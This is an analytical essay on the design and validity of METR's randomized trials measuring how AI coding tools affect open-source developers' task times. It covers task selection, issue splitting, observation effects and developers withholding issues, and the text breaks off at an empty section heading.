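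Philipp Burckhardt's *Using AI in the development of stdlib* gives the clearest example of how the study affected which issues developers worked on. He and Muhammad Haris work on stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing. Their issues included new mathematical functions, automatic checks of the project's coding style, build scripts and bug fixes. Burckhardt had tried Cursor's AI agent early on, liked the results, and was eager to use it on a backlog of tools that the project wanted. He suspects that participants with AI experience may have unconsciously chosen issues that suited AI.

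Burckhardt adds that this should have biased the study toward a speedup, which makes a slowdown more notable. The argument is sound, but it covers only one kind of selection. AI did better on the issues where developers expected more from it, so a list with too many such issues should make AI look better than it would on their usual work. However, other developers may have left out exactly the issues for which they most wanted AI, and Burckhardt calls the overall direction of the possible biases ambiguous.

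Together these six developers account for 105 of the 246 issues. Their lists came from an old backlog, a plan for the next two months, the bugs in a recent release, and a set of tools that one developer was keen to build with AI. METR gave everyone the same instructions, but the lists differ in how closely they match the work each developer would otherwise have done. An average over them therefore doesn't represent any single kind of target work.

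### Familiar and unfamiliar issues

These differences matter only if AI's effect varies with the kind of task, and the trial provides some evidence that it does. For roughly the second half of the issues, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), and how much they would need to look things up from 1 (extensive documentation or searching) to 3 (could do it entirely from memory).

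AI slowed developers more on issues where they rated their experience 4 or 5. Becker and colleagues also report more slowdown where developers needed fewer outside resources, but they describe the scale for that comparison backwards. They count ratings of 1 and 2 as low need, even though 1 means the developer needed extensive documentation. This is probably an error in the write-up. If the same error is in the analysis, the slowdown was greater where developers needed more resources, so the experience ratings are safer evidence.

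The developers' comments fit the same pattern. During the study, one of them first used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change, and estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that in a specialized part of the code that he maintained himself, there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Burckhardt found AI helpful for a command-line tool whose syntax he kept having to look up because he rarely used it. Such self-reports proved unreliable about AI's average effect, but developers had some ability to judge which issues suited AI better.

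Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, finds the developers' familiarity with their code the most convincing of METR's explanations for the slowdown. Goedecke, an engineer who didn't take part, says he is much faster than Claude at fixing bugs in code he knows well, and can sometimes almost dictate the fix after reading the bug report. He mostly uses AI when a task is slightly outside his comfort zone. He also notes that nearly all the projects METR could name are libraries or compilers, which other programs depend on, so they have higher standards than a startup's prototype. Even if the issues were typical of these developers' work, they may not resemble the work of someone building internal dashboards.

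However, the statistical evidence is weak. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible influences on the result and strongly caution against relying on any one of them, because the trial was too small to test so many. The confidence interval for all 246 issues is wide, and each group in the familiarity comparison contains only about a quarter of them. If completion times vary equally in both groups, an estimate of +20% in one of them would have an interval of roughly -12% to +64%. Only a very large difference between the groups would be statistically significant, such as a 40% slowdown on familiar issues and a 10% speedup on unfamiliar ones.

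So putting these subgroup results into the reweighting formula is unlikely to give a reliable answer for another team. The results do support including familiarity among the things to compare. Greater familiarity may also partly explain why METR found a slowdown while the set-task experiments, which gave people code they had never seen, found speedups.

### Why the direction of the bias is unclear

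Becker and colleagues think that, because of how tasks were selected, the issues may have been smaller, better scoped and more clearly defined than the developers' average work. They say the net effect on their result is unclear.

Earlier research suggests that AI performs better on well-defined tasks. If so, the trial's well-defined issues made AI look more useful than it would be on the developers' usual work, where the slowdown would be larger than 19%. But a clear description also helps the developer. Someone with five years on a project may read a precise bug report, know which file to open, and finish before an AI tool has searched the code. AI can save little time in such cases, so the trial would have understated its usefulness.

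A clearer issue description can move the time effect in either direction, because the effect is a ratio and depends on whether the time with AI or the time without it falls by a larger proportion. Suppose a vague issue takes 3 hours without AI and 3.3 hours with it, a slowdown of 10%. A clearer description cuts the time without AI to 1.5 hours. If the time with AI falls to 1.35 hours, AI now saves 10%. If it falls only to 1.8 hours, the slowdown grows to 20%.

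Denicola's experience is more like the second case. The issues where he couldn't use AI were small, well-understood problems in code he knew thoroughly, and he just wrote the solution. With AI, he spent time correcting tests that didn't follow jsdom's conventions and arguing with a model that kept using an outdated version of a web standard. But a few issues can't settle much, as his two worst overruns show. He expected the slow test to take 30 minutes and a batch of new tests to take an hour, and each took more than four hours with AI, but either might have taken even longer by hand.

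Developers' ratings could answer more of this question than anecdotes can. METR already asked developers to rate their experience with each type of task before assigning it. It could also have asked them to rate how clearly each issue was defined, and to rate a random sample of their earlier work on the same scale. The ratings of the study's issues would show whether AI's effect depends on clarity, and comparing them with the ratings of earlier work would show how much the study's issues differed in clarity from the usual ones.

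## What does breaking large issues into smaller ones change?

The developers in METR's early-2025 trial listed smaller issues than they usually worked on, largely because METR asked them to. When recruiting, METR had invited people whose projects had lists of work taking anywhere from a few minutes to a few days. But for the trial's list, it wanted issues that would ideally take less than four hours, and preferably two or less. METR told developers to "feel free to take big issues and break them down into relevant steps" if an issue could reasonably become several pull requests.

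One summary by Becker and colleagues gives two hours as the maximum length of an issue, while another says developers split issues "if possible". The developers seem to have followed the looser version. They forecast that, without AI, the AI-allowed issues would take 116 minutes on average and the others 106, with standard deviations of 80 and 63 minutes. So some issues were probably well over two hours, but eight-hour issues can't have been common. One developer described the issues as the usual set of tasks, "but sampled from the small end."

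Sampling small issues is different from splitting large ones. A developer who skips big features and lists ten small bugs has changed the task mix, but each bug is still a normal piece of work. Splitting one feature into four issues creates tasks that might never have existed separately, and the list may leave out the work of fitting them together. Becker and colleagues don't report how many of the 246 issues began as parts of something larger, so readers can't tell from the average size how much splitting took place.

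### Why small issues are attractive

Breaking large issues into smaller ones gives researchers more randomized issues for the same money. METR planned to fund around 40 hours of work per developer, which is enough for 20 two-hour issues but only 5 eight-hour ones. If the developers had spent the trial's roughly 490 hours on eight-hour features, METR would have had about 61 of them, and the confidence interval would have been about twice as wide, assuming the same scatter in completion times. It would have run from about -13% to +62% instead of from +2% to +39%, which is too wide to show whether AI slowed people down.

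Even researchers who want small issues don't want developers to split them just to earn more. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each completed issue to encourage fast work, but decided against it because developers might have split their issues or lowered their standards. With a bonus of $300 per issue, for example, a developer would earn $300 for an eight-hour feature filed as one issue and $1,200 if it were split into four. At METR's rate of $150 per hour, the developer would earn $1,200 either way.

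Hourly pay also has a drawback, because developers don't earn more by finishing early. This could bias the measured effect of AI on task time if developers relaxed more in one condition than in the other. For example, someone who earns the same while waiting for a slow AI tool as while writing code has less reason to give up on the tool. Becker and colleagues expect that hourly pay had little effect on behavior beyond encouraging people to take part. That seems plausible for developers who cared about their own projects, but the researchers couldn't test it.

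### Work that nobody times

Before splitting a feature, a developer has to make design decisions, often hard ones, about where the boundaries go, what each piece will pass to the next, and which piece to build first. METR paid developers for up to two hours of making their issue lists but didn't count that time toward any issue. It asked them to time their active work on an issue from understanding it to having a pull request ready to merge.

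This planning is also one reason small issues tend to be better specified, since the person who wrote them has already decided much of what each one should do. Weber and colleagues removed the same kind of work from their Python experiment by dividing the tasks in advance. In METR's trial, the developers thought the problem through and divided it themselves, but they did so before random assignment, and the time wasn't counted. The trial therefore can't show whether AI would have helped them plan.

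The measured time included some of the work of joining the pieces. METR's instructions told developers to count time spent resolving merge conflicts, which arise when two changes edit the same lines of code. But if two finished pieces handle an empty field in incompatible ways, the hours spent discovering and fixing the problem count only if the developer adds them to one of the pieces or had already listed making the pieces work together as an issue.

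Leaving integration time out of a study can greatly change the measured effect of AI. For example, a feature might take eight hours by hand, six for coding and two for integration. The developer splits the coding into pieces, and nobody times the integration. AI cuts coding time by 20%, but integration takes 25% longer because the developer knows the AI-written code less well. The measured saving is 20%, but the whole feature takes 7.3 hours instead of 8, a saving of about 9%.

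| How the developer works | Coding | Integration | Total hours | Time effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | |
| AI on each piece, counting only the pieces | 4.8 | not timed | 4.8 instead of 6 | -20% |
| AI on each piece, counting everything | 4.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 | -9% |
| Agent given the whole feature | | | 3.0 | -63% |

AI saves 20% of the time on the pieces but only 9% on the feature as a whole. If integration took more than 60% longer with AI, the developer would be slower overall, even though the pieces would still take 20% less time.

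In the last row, the developer hands the entire feature to an agent, an AI system that searches the code, edits it and runs tests without waiting for instructions at each step. The developer spends three hours describing the feature, answering questions and checking the result. This saves far more time than using AI on the separate pieces, and a trial that includes only the pieces can't measure the difference.

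### When an agent can't have the whole feature

A developer in the trial could give an agent any single piece assigned to the AI-allowed condition, but could give it the whole feature only if every piece was assigned to that condition. If a feature has four pieces and each has a 50% chance of allowing AI, all four allow it in 1 of 16 cases. In another 1 of 16, the developer has to do everything by hand, and in the other 14, AI is allowed for some pieces but not others.

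Even in the lucky case, the developer has to report a separate time for each piece. If an agent builds all four at once and the developer spends three hours checking them together, there is no natural way to divide those hours among the pieces. METR let developers put several issues into one pull request if they marked which saved changes belonged to which issue, but those marks don't show how much time each issue took.

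### Pieces that affect each other

Mixed features cause a statistical problem too. To treat the difference between the two conditions as the effect of AI, researchers have to assume that the time an issue takes depends on its own condition and not on the conditions of the other issues. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference between units. If $a_j$ is 1 when AI is allowed on issue $j$ and 0 when it isn't, the assumption is that

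$$T_i(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n) = T_i(a_i)$$

Treating the smaller issues as independent is reasonable for two unrelated bugs but doubtful for two halves of one feature, because a developer has to read and test the first half while writing the second.

Suppose a feature has two pieces that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.6 hours with AI. If AI wrote the first piece, the second takes an extra half hour because the developer has to study unfamiliar code. Each piece is randomly assigned to be done by hand or with AI, so there are four equally likely combinations.

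| First piece | Second piece | Hours for first | Hours for second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No AI | AI | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| AI | No AI | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| AI | AI | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Over many such features, the AI-allowed pieces average 1.73 hours and the AI-disallowed ones 2.13, a time effect of -19%. But a developer who uses AI throughout needs 3.7 hours instead of 4, an effect of only -7.5%. Randomization can't fix this, because the extra half hour caused by using AI is added to AI-allowed and AI-disallowed second pieces equally often, so it mostly cancels out in the comparison.

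The trial can also understate the time AI saves. If AI writes such thorough tests for the first piece that the second takes half an hour less, the measured effect would be -21%, while the true effect on the whole feature would be about -33%.

METR's requests to developers were somewhat at odds. It asked for independent issues, which would prevent interference, but it also invited developers to break large issues into steps, and the steps of one feature are seldom independent. How much this affected the trial depends on how many linked pieces there were. A safer design would randomize by feature, with all of a feature's pieces in the same condition. Effects between pieces would then count toward the condition that caused them, and developers could hand whole features to an agent. However, there would be fewer units to randomize, which would widen the confidence interval.

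### Issues that grow after the coin flip

AI could still change how much work a developer did on each listed issue, and participants differed on whether it had. One said that without AI he probably wouldn't have put so much effort into getting a project's Python tooling right. Another used AI to make tedious changes that might not have seemed worth making by hand. For others the work stayed the same, including one who said "the scope is not variable" because he knew from experience how a change should look.

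How much this could matter depends on whether the 47% more code that developers wrote per forecast hour with AI reflects more useful work. The difference could be chance, and lines of code are a poor measure of work, partly because programs generate some files automatically. If lines of code did measure useful work, developers would have done 47% more work in 19% more time. The same amount of work would then have taken about 19% less time with AI, which is a speedup rather than a slowdown.

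The smaller slowdown among developers who reported such growth is only weak evidence against this explanation. The study had only 16 developers, who judged the growth of their own issues after it ended. Developers who benefited most from AI may also have been the ones who took on extra work with it, so they could show less slowdown even if the extra work made their issues take longer.

Splitting issues probably limits this growth, since "add a test for empty input" leaves less room for extras than "improve the importer". That makes the times easier to compare. But if AI's benefit in ordinary work comes partly from building loosely defined features more thoroughly, studies that use narrow issues won't measure that benefit.

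### Did size matter in the trial itself?

Becker and colleagues give no separate time effects for small and large issues. The closest evidence is a comparison of the full range of completion times, in which AI-allowed issues took longer than AI-disallowed ones at nearly every quantile, including the median. So the slowdown doesn't seem to have come only from small issues or only from large ones. This is a rough check, because it ranks issues by how long they took, which AI may have changed, and because the AI-allowed issues were slightly larger.

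It would be better to group issues by the developers' forecasts, which they made before the coin flip. An analyst could add one term to METR's regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \gamma\,\text{AI}_i \log\frac{\hat{T}_i}{2\text{ hours}} + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the time effect for a two-hour issue, and $\gamma$ is how that effect changes with issue size. If $\gamma$ is negative, AI does better on larger issues. But with so few large issues, an estimate for an eight-hour feature would rely heavily on assuming that the trend stays linear. It would also describe large issues that developers had chosen not to split, which may differ from the ones they did split.

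Other evidence from the time suggests that AI would not have done much better on whole features. One participant said that a refactoring had been "too big" and that AI had "introduced as many errors as it fixed". In preliminary results from Becker and colleagues, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core code for an issue from the trial's projects, but they tended to leave out documentation or tests, or miss style requirements. If agents couldn't finish a two-hour issue to the standard of these projects, limiting issues to two hours made little difference to the trial's findings.

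### What a two-hour limit leaves out now

Agents have since become much better at long tasks. METR tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). METR's set included 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra notes that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

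That was in early 2026. METR published newer results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but still do worse than people on work that calls for judgment.

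These lengths can't be compared directly with those of the issues in the early-2025 trial. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the human times were new to each task. An issue that takes two hours for someone with five years on a project could take a newcomer much longer, and so count as a longer task on this scale. The human times are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

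METR counts something as a long task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a developer can list a day of unrelated bug fixes as separate issues without losing anything. A two-hour limit instead removes work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

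How much splitting a task reduces its difficulty may depend on the task's original length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Splitting a half-hour task into five-minute ones would therefore do little to make the work easier for an agent, but splitting an eight-hour feature into two-hour pieces should make each piece noticeably easier than the whole.

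Real work is harder for agents than these test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Difficulty also depends on the type of work as well as its length, with estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

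Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so high reliability is limited to very short ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal figures with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and so puts that estimate at about 12 minutes. Naam thinks the gap arises because benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade. If so, agents will still often fail on two-hour issues, and a trial that uses such issues still tests them on difficult work.

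But an agent doesn't have to be reliable to be worth trying on a whole feature. In the eight-hour example, using AI on each piece takes 7.3 hours, and an agent that succeeds with the whole feature takes 3 hours of the developer's time. Suppose that when the agent fails, the developer loses an hour finding out and then does the feature in pieces, for a total of 8.3 hours. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time is

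$$3p + 8.3(1 - p)$$

Trying the agent first takes less than 7.3 hours on average whenever $p$ is above about 19%. OpenAI's rates come from a different kind of work, but they show how quickly the better choice can change. At March's 13%, trying the agent first takes an average of 7.6 hours, so splitting the feature is faster. At October's 35%, trying the agent first takes 6.4 hours, 19% less than working by hand. A developer who could tell in advance which features the agent would finish would save about 28%.

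If AI had not improved at the individual pieces between the two months, a trial that timed only those pieces would have found -20% in both.

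## Does being observed change how developers work?

Even if the issues in a trial match a developer's ordinary work in kind and size, knowing that researchers are watching may change how the developer handles them. A person who normally reads the news while the tests run may not do so with a screen recorder on. This observation effect is better known as the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago, although the evidence from that factory is weak.

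### The Hawthorne factory

In 1924, the National Research Council began experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant to test whether better lighting made workers more productive. Until 1927, engineers varied the artificial light in up to three rooms, where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. The textbook account of the results was not based on a formal analysis of the data, which experts thought had been destroyed. In that account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, so the workers must have been responding to the attention.

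Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analyzed archived records of the plant's lighting experiments. The engineers had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low. In the journal version, Levitt and List (2011) call the famous patterns "entirely fictional".

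They did find hints of a smaller effect. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. They also reasoned that if workers were reacting to the experiment, they should respond more to the lamps, which the engineers controlled and told them about, than to sunlight. The workers did, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

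Later studies give better evidence that observation can change behavior. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers concluded there is "no single Hawthorne effect". In one, intensive-care staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse watched them secretly, and on 45% after the hospital announced the observation. In another, obstetricians estimated babies' weights before birth no more accurately when they knew researchers were studying their accuracy.

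One possible reason for the difference is that people can decide to clean their hands more often but can't simply decide to estimate better. Programming involves both kinds of behavior, since a developer can choose to write an extra test or stay off social media but can't choose to understand a bug sooner.

Two other reactions to a study are easy to confuse with an observation effect. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and try to provide it, so a developer who thinks METR wants AI to look good might hurry on the AI-allowed issues. A developer who has lost a favorite tool may also work harder to prove it isn't needed, which textbooks call compensatory rivalry. Turning off the screen recorder might remove the effect of being watched, but it wouldn't stop either of these reactions. Both also tend to change the times in one condition more than in the other, which biases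 a trial.

### When observation distorts the time effect

Suppose that observation multiplies completion times by $m_0$ when developers work without AI and by $m_1$ when they may use it. If $E$ is the time effect without observation, written as a decimal, the measured effect satisfies

$$1 + E_{\text{measured}} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}\,(1 + E)$$

If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are equal, they cancel, and the trial's estimate is correct however much observation changes behavior. The example in the table is a task that takes 100 minutes unobserved, with or without AI, so the true time effect is zero.

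| What observation does | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Measured time effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts both times by 10% | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| Cuts only the time with AI by 10% | 100 | 90 | -10% |
| Cuts the time without AI by 10%, adds 5% to the time with AI | 90 | 105 | +17% |

In the last row, a tool that makes no difference appears to slow developers down by about 17%, because 1.05 divided by 0.9 is 1.17.

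A 2015 trial tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups, although public health data showed a decrease. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, wondered whether the trial had caused the rise. If it raised vaccination by the same proportion in both groups, it inflated both totals without changing the ratio between them.

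Being observed leaves the measured percentage saving unchanged only if it changes task times by the same percentage with and without AI. For example, if AI cuts a task from 120 minutes to 60, it saves 50% of the time. If keeping records for the study adds 10 minutes either way, the times become 130 and 70, and the measured saving falls to 46%.

### Observation in METR's early-2025 trial

The developers in METR's early-2025 trial knew they were in a study and knew which of their issues allowed AI. They recorded their screens, logged their time and rated the effort each issue took. Most also had one to four check-in calls, in which METR's staff asked about their progress and experience with AI.

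Some of this attention applied only to work with AI. METR trained every developer to use the Cursor editor. If a recording showed an easy way for a developer to improve, staff sometimes emailed a tip, such as pointing the AI to the relevant files. This help probably made AI look better than it would for someone who installed the editor and got no help. On the other hand, METR asked developers to note which models they used, and where, on AI-allowed issues. If a developer counted note-taking as work time, three minutes of it would add 2.5% to a two-hour issue.

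Being watched could also make developers check AI-written code more carefully than usual. In the exit survey, 75% said they read every line of it. In the recordings that METR labeled in detail, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Even if they did all of that only because they were being recorded, removing it would still leave a slowdown of about 8%, down from 19%. They would surely have done most of it anyway, since these projects have strict code review.

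Being recorded could also have reduced the measured slowdown. One developer said that he "spends time on Twitter" while waiting for AI, and the recordings show somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed. If developers would have idled even more without being recorded, AI slowed them more in ordinary work than it did in the trial.

Becker and colleagues report that the developers said the recording and record-keeping broadly didn't affect them much. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the same developers misjudged whether AI made them faster.

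The changes in the last row of the table would account for nearly the whole slowdown, since dividing 1.19 by that row's 1.17 gives 1.02. For the developers to have been right that AI saved them 20%, observation would have had to cut their times by 20% on issues without AI and add 19% on issues with it. Changes that large are hard to reconcile with developers saying that the study barely affected them. So an observation effect could plausibly explain why METR found a slowdown instead of no effect, but probably not why it didn't find the speedup the developers believed they had.

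### Overusing AI because of the study

Several developers told METR that being in the experiment sometimes led them to overuse AI in unproductive ways. This is the most direct evidence that the study changed how they worked, and the change would have added time only to issues where AI was allowed. They may have been trying to help, since METR had advertised the study as a test of AI tools.

Developers were free not to use AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. They might have kept using it because of the study, or because they wrongly believed it was helping. An estimate of AI's effect on ordinary work should include the effect of that mistaken belief, which would also occur there, but not the effect of overuse caused by the study. The two are hard to tell apart. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding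 the result and doing the work by hand, which either explanation could account for.

After the trial, METR asked developers whether they had used AI as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Becker and colleagues say in one place that developers who experimented or maximized their use were slowed more than those who used AI normally, but in another that the slowdown was similar. Overall, they found no clear evidence that the way developers used AI affected the slowdown.

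The trial was too small to settle this. If half of the issues came from normal users, even the difference between a 2% slowdown for them and a 39% slowdown for everyone else would barely be statistically significant. The developers also sorted themselves into these groups, which may have differed in other ways. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, and people with a new tool tend to experiment whether or not anyone is studying them.

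The developers used no AI in about 16% of the labeled recordings in which it was allowed, so they at least didn't feel obliged to use it every time.

### What the recordings can confirm

The recordings may have changed the developers' behavior, but they also allowed METR to check it. On the recorded issues, the slowdown was almost the same by recording length (25%) as by the developers' own time logs (24%), so they don't seem to have shaded their logs in favor of either condition. (This check is less useful when a developer runs several AI agents at once, because the length of a recording then doesn't show how much time each issue took.)

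METR also checked 54 labeled recordings of issues where AI was disallowed and found AI use in 3 of them. At least one appeared accidental. If AI slowed developers as much on those issues as on others, full compliance would have raised the measured slowdown only from 19% to about 20%. With so few recordings, the true violation rate could be as high as 15%, and correcting for that would raise the slowdown to about 23%. METR had already excluded one developer for widespread cheating.

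The labeled recordings aren't a random sample, though. METR's labelers started with the shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after code review. Developers could also have broken the rules while the recorder was off.

Neither check can detect an observation effect, because both describe how developers behaved while METR was studying them. If a developer rushed through an AI-disallowed issue because they were being recorded, the recording and the time log would both be shorter and would still agree.

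An effect that fades would be a better sign that people are reacting to being observed. In one study from the review by McCambridge and colleagues, patients reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on consultations, but the improvement was gone after 10 to 15 consultations. Becker and colleagues tried leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues that each developer completed, and the slowdown stayed about the same. They were testing whether inexperience with AI explained the slowdown, but the result is also weak evidence against a reaction to observation that wears off. It is weak because leaving out eight issues per developer leaves only 29 of the 136 AI-allowed issues, and the recorder was still running for those.

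Researchers could test whether recording causes the slowdown by switching the recorder off for a random half of the issues in each condition. If AI had the same effect on completion time in both halves, recording would not be the cause. Researchers could rely on developers' own logs for the unrecorded half, since those logs agreed well with the recordings. Like any comparison between subgroups, this test would require far more issues than estimating the overall effect.

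Researchers could also adapt Levitt and List's comparison between lamps and sunlight. When an AI service goes down, developers lose the tool without a researcher taking it away. If work slows much more during outages than on AI-disallowed issues, the developers in the trial may have been making a special effort. The comparison would be rough, since an outage can interrupt a task that someone had planned to do with AI.

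### Studying developers without telling them

Another solution is not to tell developers about the study. Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition to Evidence*, followed 300 engineers at their company for a year as it introduced its own AI tools for reviewing and writing code. They say they did not tell the engineers about the observation. Software collected most of the data from the company's code repositories and the AI tools.

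The results look very good for AI. The average time to complete a pull request fell from about 151 hours in the first six months to 100 in the next six, and the part spent in review fell from 129 hours to 91. The 30 heaviest users of the tools shipped 61% more code than before, while the 30 lightest shipped 11% less.

Kumar and colleagues didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, which is a more serious problem than observation. The company introduced its AI reviewer at the start of the first six months, so this "baseline" already included AI. The researchers also mention process improvements between the two periods, which could have shortened reviews by themselves. When they compared heavy and light users, they described the groups as matched on past productivity, but the light users had shipped 50% more code than the heavy users before the code-writing tool arrived. An engineer who moves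 from planning to a busy stretch of coding will use a code-writing tool more and ship more code, even if the tool doesn't help.

The engineers also had some awareness of being watched. The company surveyed 228 of them about the AI tools while it was still collecting data, and recruited enthusiasts to promote the tools within teams. An engineer could easily have concluded that management wanted them to use AI. Some of this pressure exists in ordinary jobs, so a study of ordinary work shouldn't necessarily remove it.

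Secrecy also limits what researchers can measure, because they can't ask developers to time their active work without revealing something about the study. The pull request times include hours when the code was waiting for a reviewer, so they can't be compared with METR's times.

People who don't know about a study can't consent to it or withdraw. This matters especially at work, where an employer could use the same data to judge performance. METR gave its participants a consent form and promised not to share their screen recordings outside METR. It is hard to see how a company could justify secretly recording its developers' screens in the same detail.

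Researchers can compromise by getting consent to observe people without revealing exactly what they are measuring. In another study from McCambridge and colleagues' review, pediatricians agreed to let researchers tape their consultations for a study of communication. The researchers actually wanted to know whether the doctors prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics don't cure. The doctors did so in 17% of observed cases and 46% of unobserved ones. The reviewers think biased data may explain some of the gap, but hiding a study's purpose doesn't guarantee normal behavior.

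### Combining recorded sessions with ordinary work

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* describes a four-day study of 22 developers at the software company SAP, all of whom gave informed consent. They attended one session at the start of the study and another at the end, each with six short tasks such as debugging and writing tests. The researchers recorded the developers' screens, typing and mouse movements, and measured physical signs of stress with a wristband. Between the sessions, the developers did their normal jobs for three days and kept a log of their tasks.

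In the recorded sessions, developers finished faster and felt less burdened with only Copilot's code suggestions or only its chat than without Copilot. When they used both on the same task, they did no better than without it. On ordinary development tasks, they reported more mental effort with AI than without it (average ratings of 4.72 and 4.14). They rated themselves slightly more productive with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

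AI seemed to reduce effort in the controlled sessions and increase it during normal work. The difference may not be due to observation, because the settings also differed in other ways. The session tasks were short exercises, while the ordinary tasks came from the developers' jobs. Developers also chose when to use AI on ordinary days, and they may have chosen it for harder work. The researchers think this is less likely, because participants said they used AI mainly for routine tasks, but they didn't measure task difficulty. To isolate the effect of observation, the researchers would have had to randomly assign AI use on comparable tasks in both settings.

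The developers were also observed on ordinary days, through their logs and task ratings. Keeping a log and rating every task makes people think about how they work, and the first recorded session had already drawn the developers' attention to AI. By the end, 16 of the 22 said they would change how they used it. One had always used AI at work but "reflected on it a bit more" during the study. A log of ordinary work from before the first session would have given the researchers a cleaner baseline, though the developers would still have known someone would read it.

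## What happens when developers hold issues back?

Developers may also hold back issues from a study if they don't want to do them without AI. This was a minor worry in METR's early-2025 trial. In the late-2025 trial it was serious enough that METR called the results unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

A trial that uses developers' own issues can lose work at four points. Developers may decline to join, leave some issues off their lists, list issues but never finish them, or finish them without a usable record of the time. Losses before random assignment reduce external validity by limiting the work to which the result applies, while later losses can threaten internal validity by biasing the comparison itself.

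### The late-2025 trial

METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 developers from the earlier one and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 issues from 143 open-source projects. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. Developers again listed their own issues before the random draw, but METR paid them $50 an hour instead of $150. During 2025, many open-source developers also began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task while the developer does something else.

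| Group | Time effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. Weighted by their precision, they average about -6%, with an interval of roughly -16% to +5%. The gap between returning and new developers is small enough to be due to chance.

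The change from +19% to -18% is harder to attribute to chance. If the two trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. But the +19% is an average over 16 developers, and only 10 of them came back, all still willing to do half of their work without AI. METR considers the second trial only very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit had grown since early 2025.

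### Who joins

For the early-2025 trial, METR looked for developers through professional networks, machine-learning forums and the contributor lists of popular projects. Becker and colleagues report that 51 developers filled out an interest survey, and that METR narrowed them down to about 20 who had contributed a lot to their projects and were able to take part. During recruitment, none of them said they were reluctant to give up AI, though people put off for that reason may never have replied. After the trial, one participant said they probably wouldn't join another because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.

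By late 2025, objections to working without AI had become common. One of the original developers was "torn" about returning because they wanted to help but enjoyed AI too much to give it up. METR concludes that the trial is missing the developers with the most optimistic expectations of AI.

These developers aren't necessarily the ones AI helps most. The early-2025 developers were optimistic too, yet AI slowed down an estimated 75% of them. By late 2025, though, someone who refused to work without an agent had probably used one for months, so their optimism may have had a better basis. Their absence matters a lot to a company whose staff use agents all day, because the trial has little data on developers who work that way.

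### What an hour without AI costs

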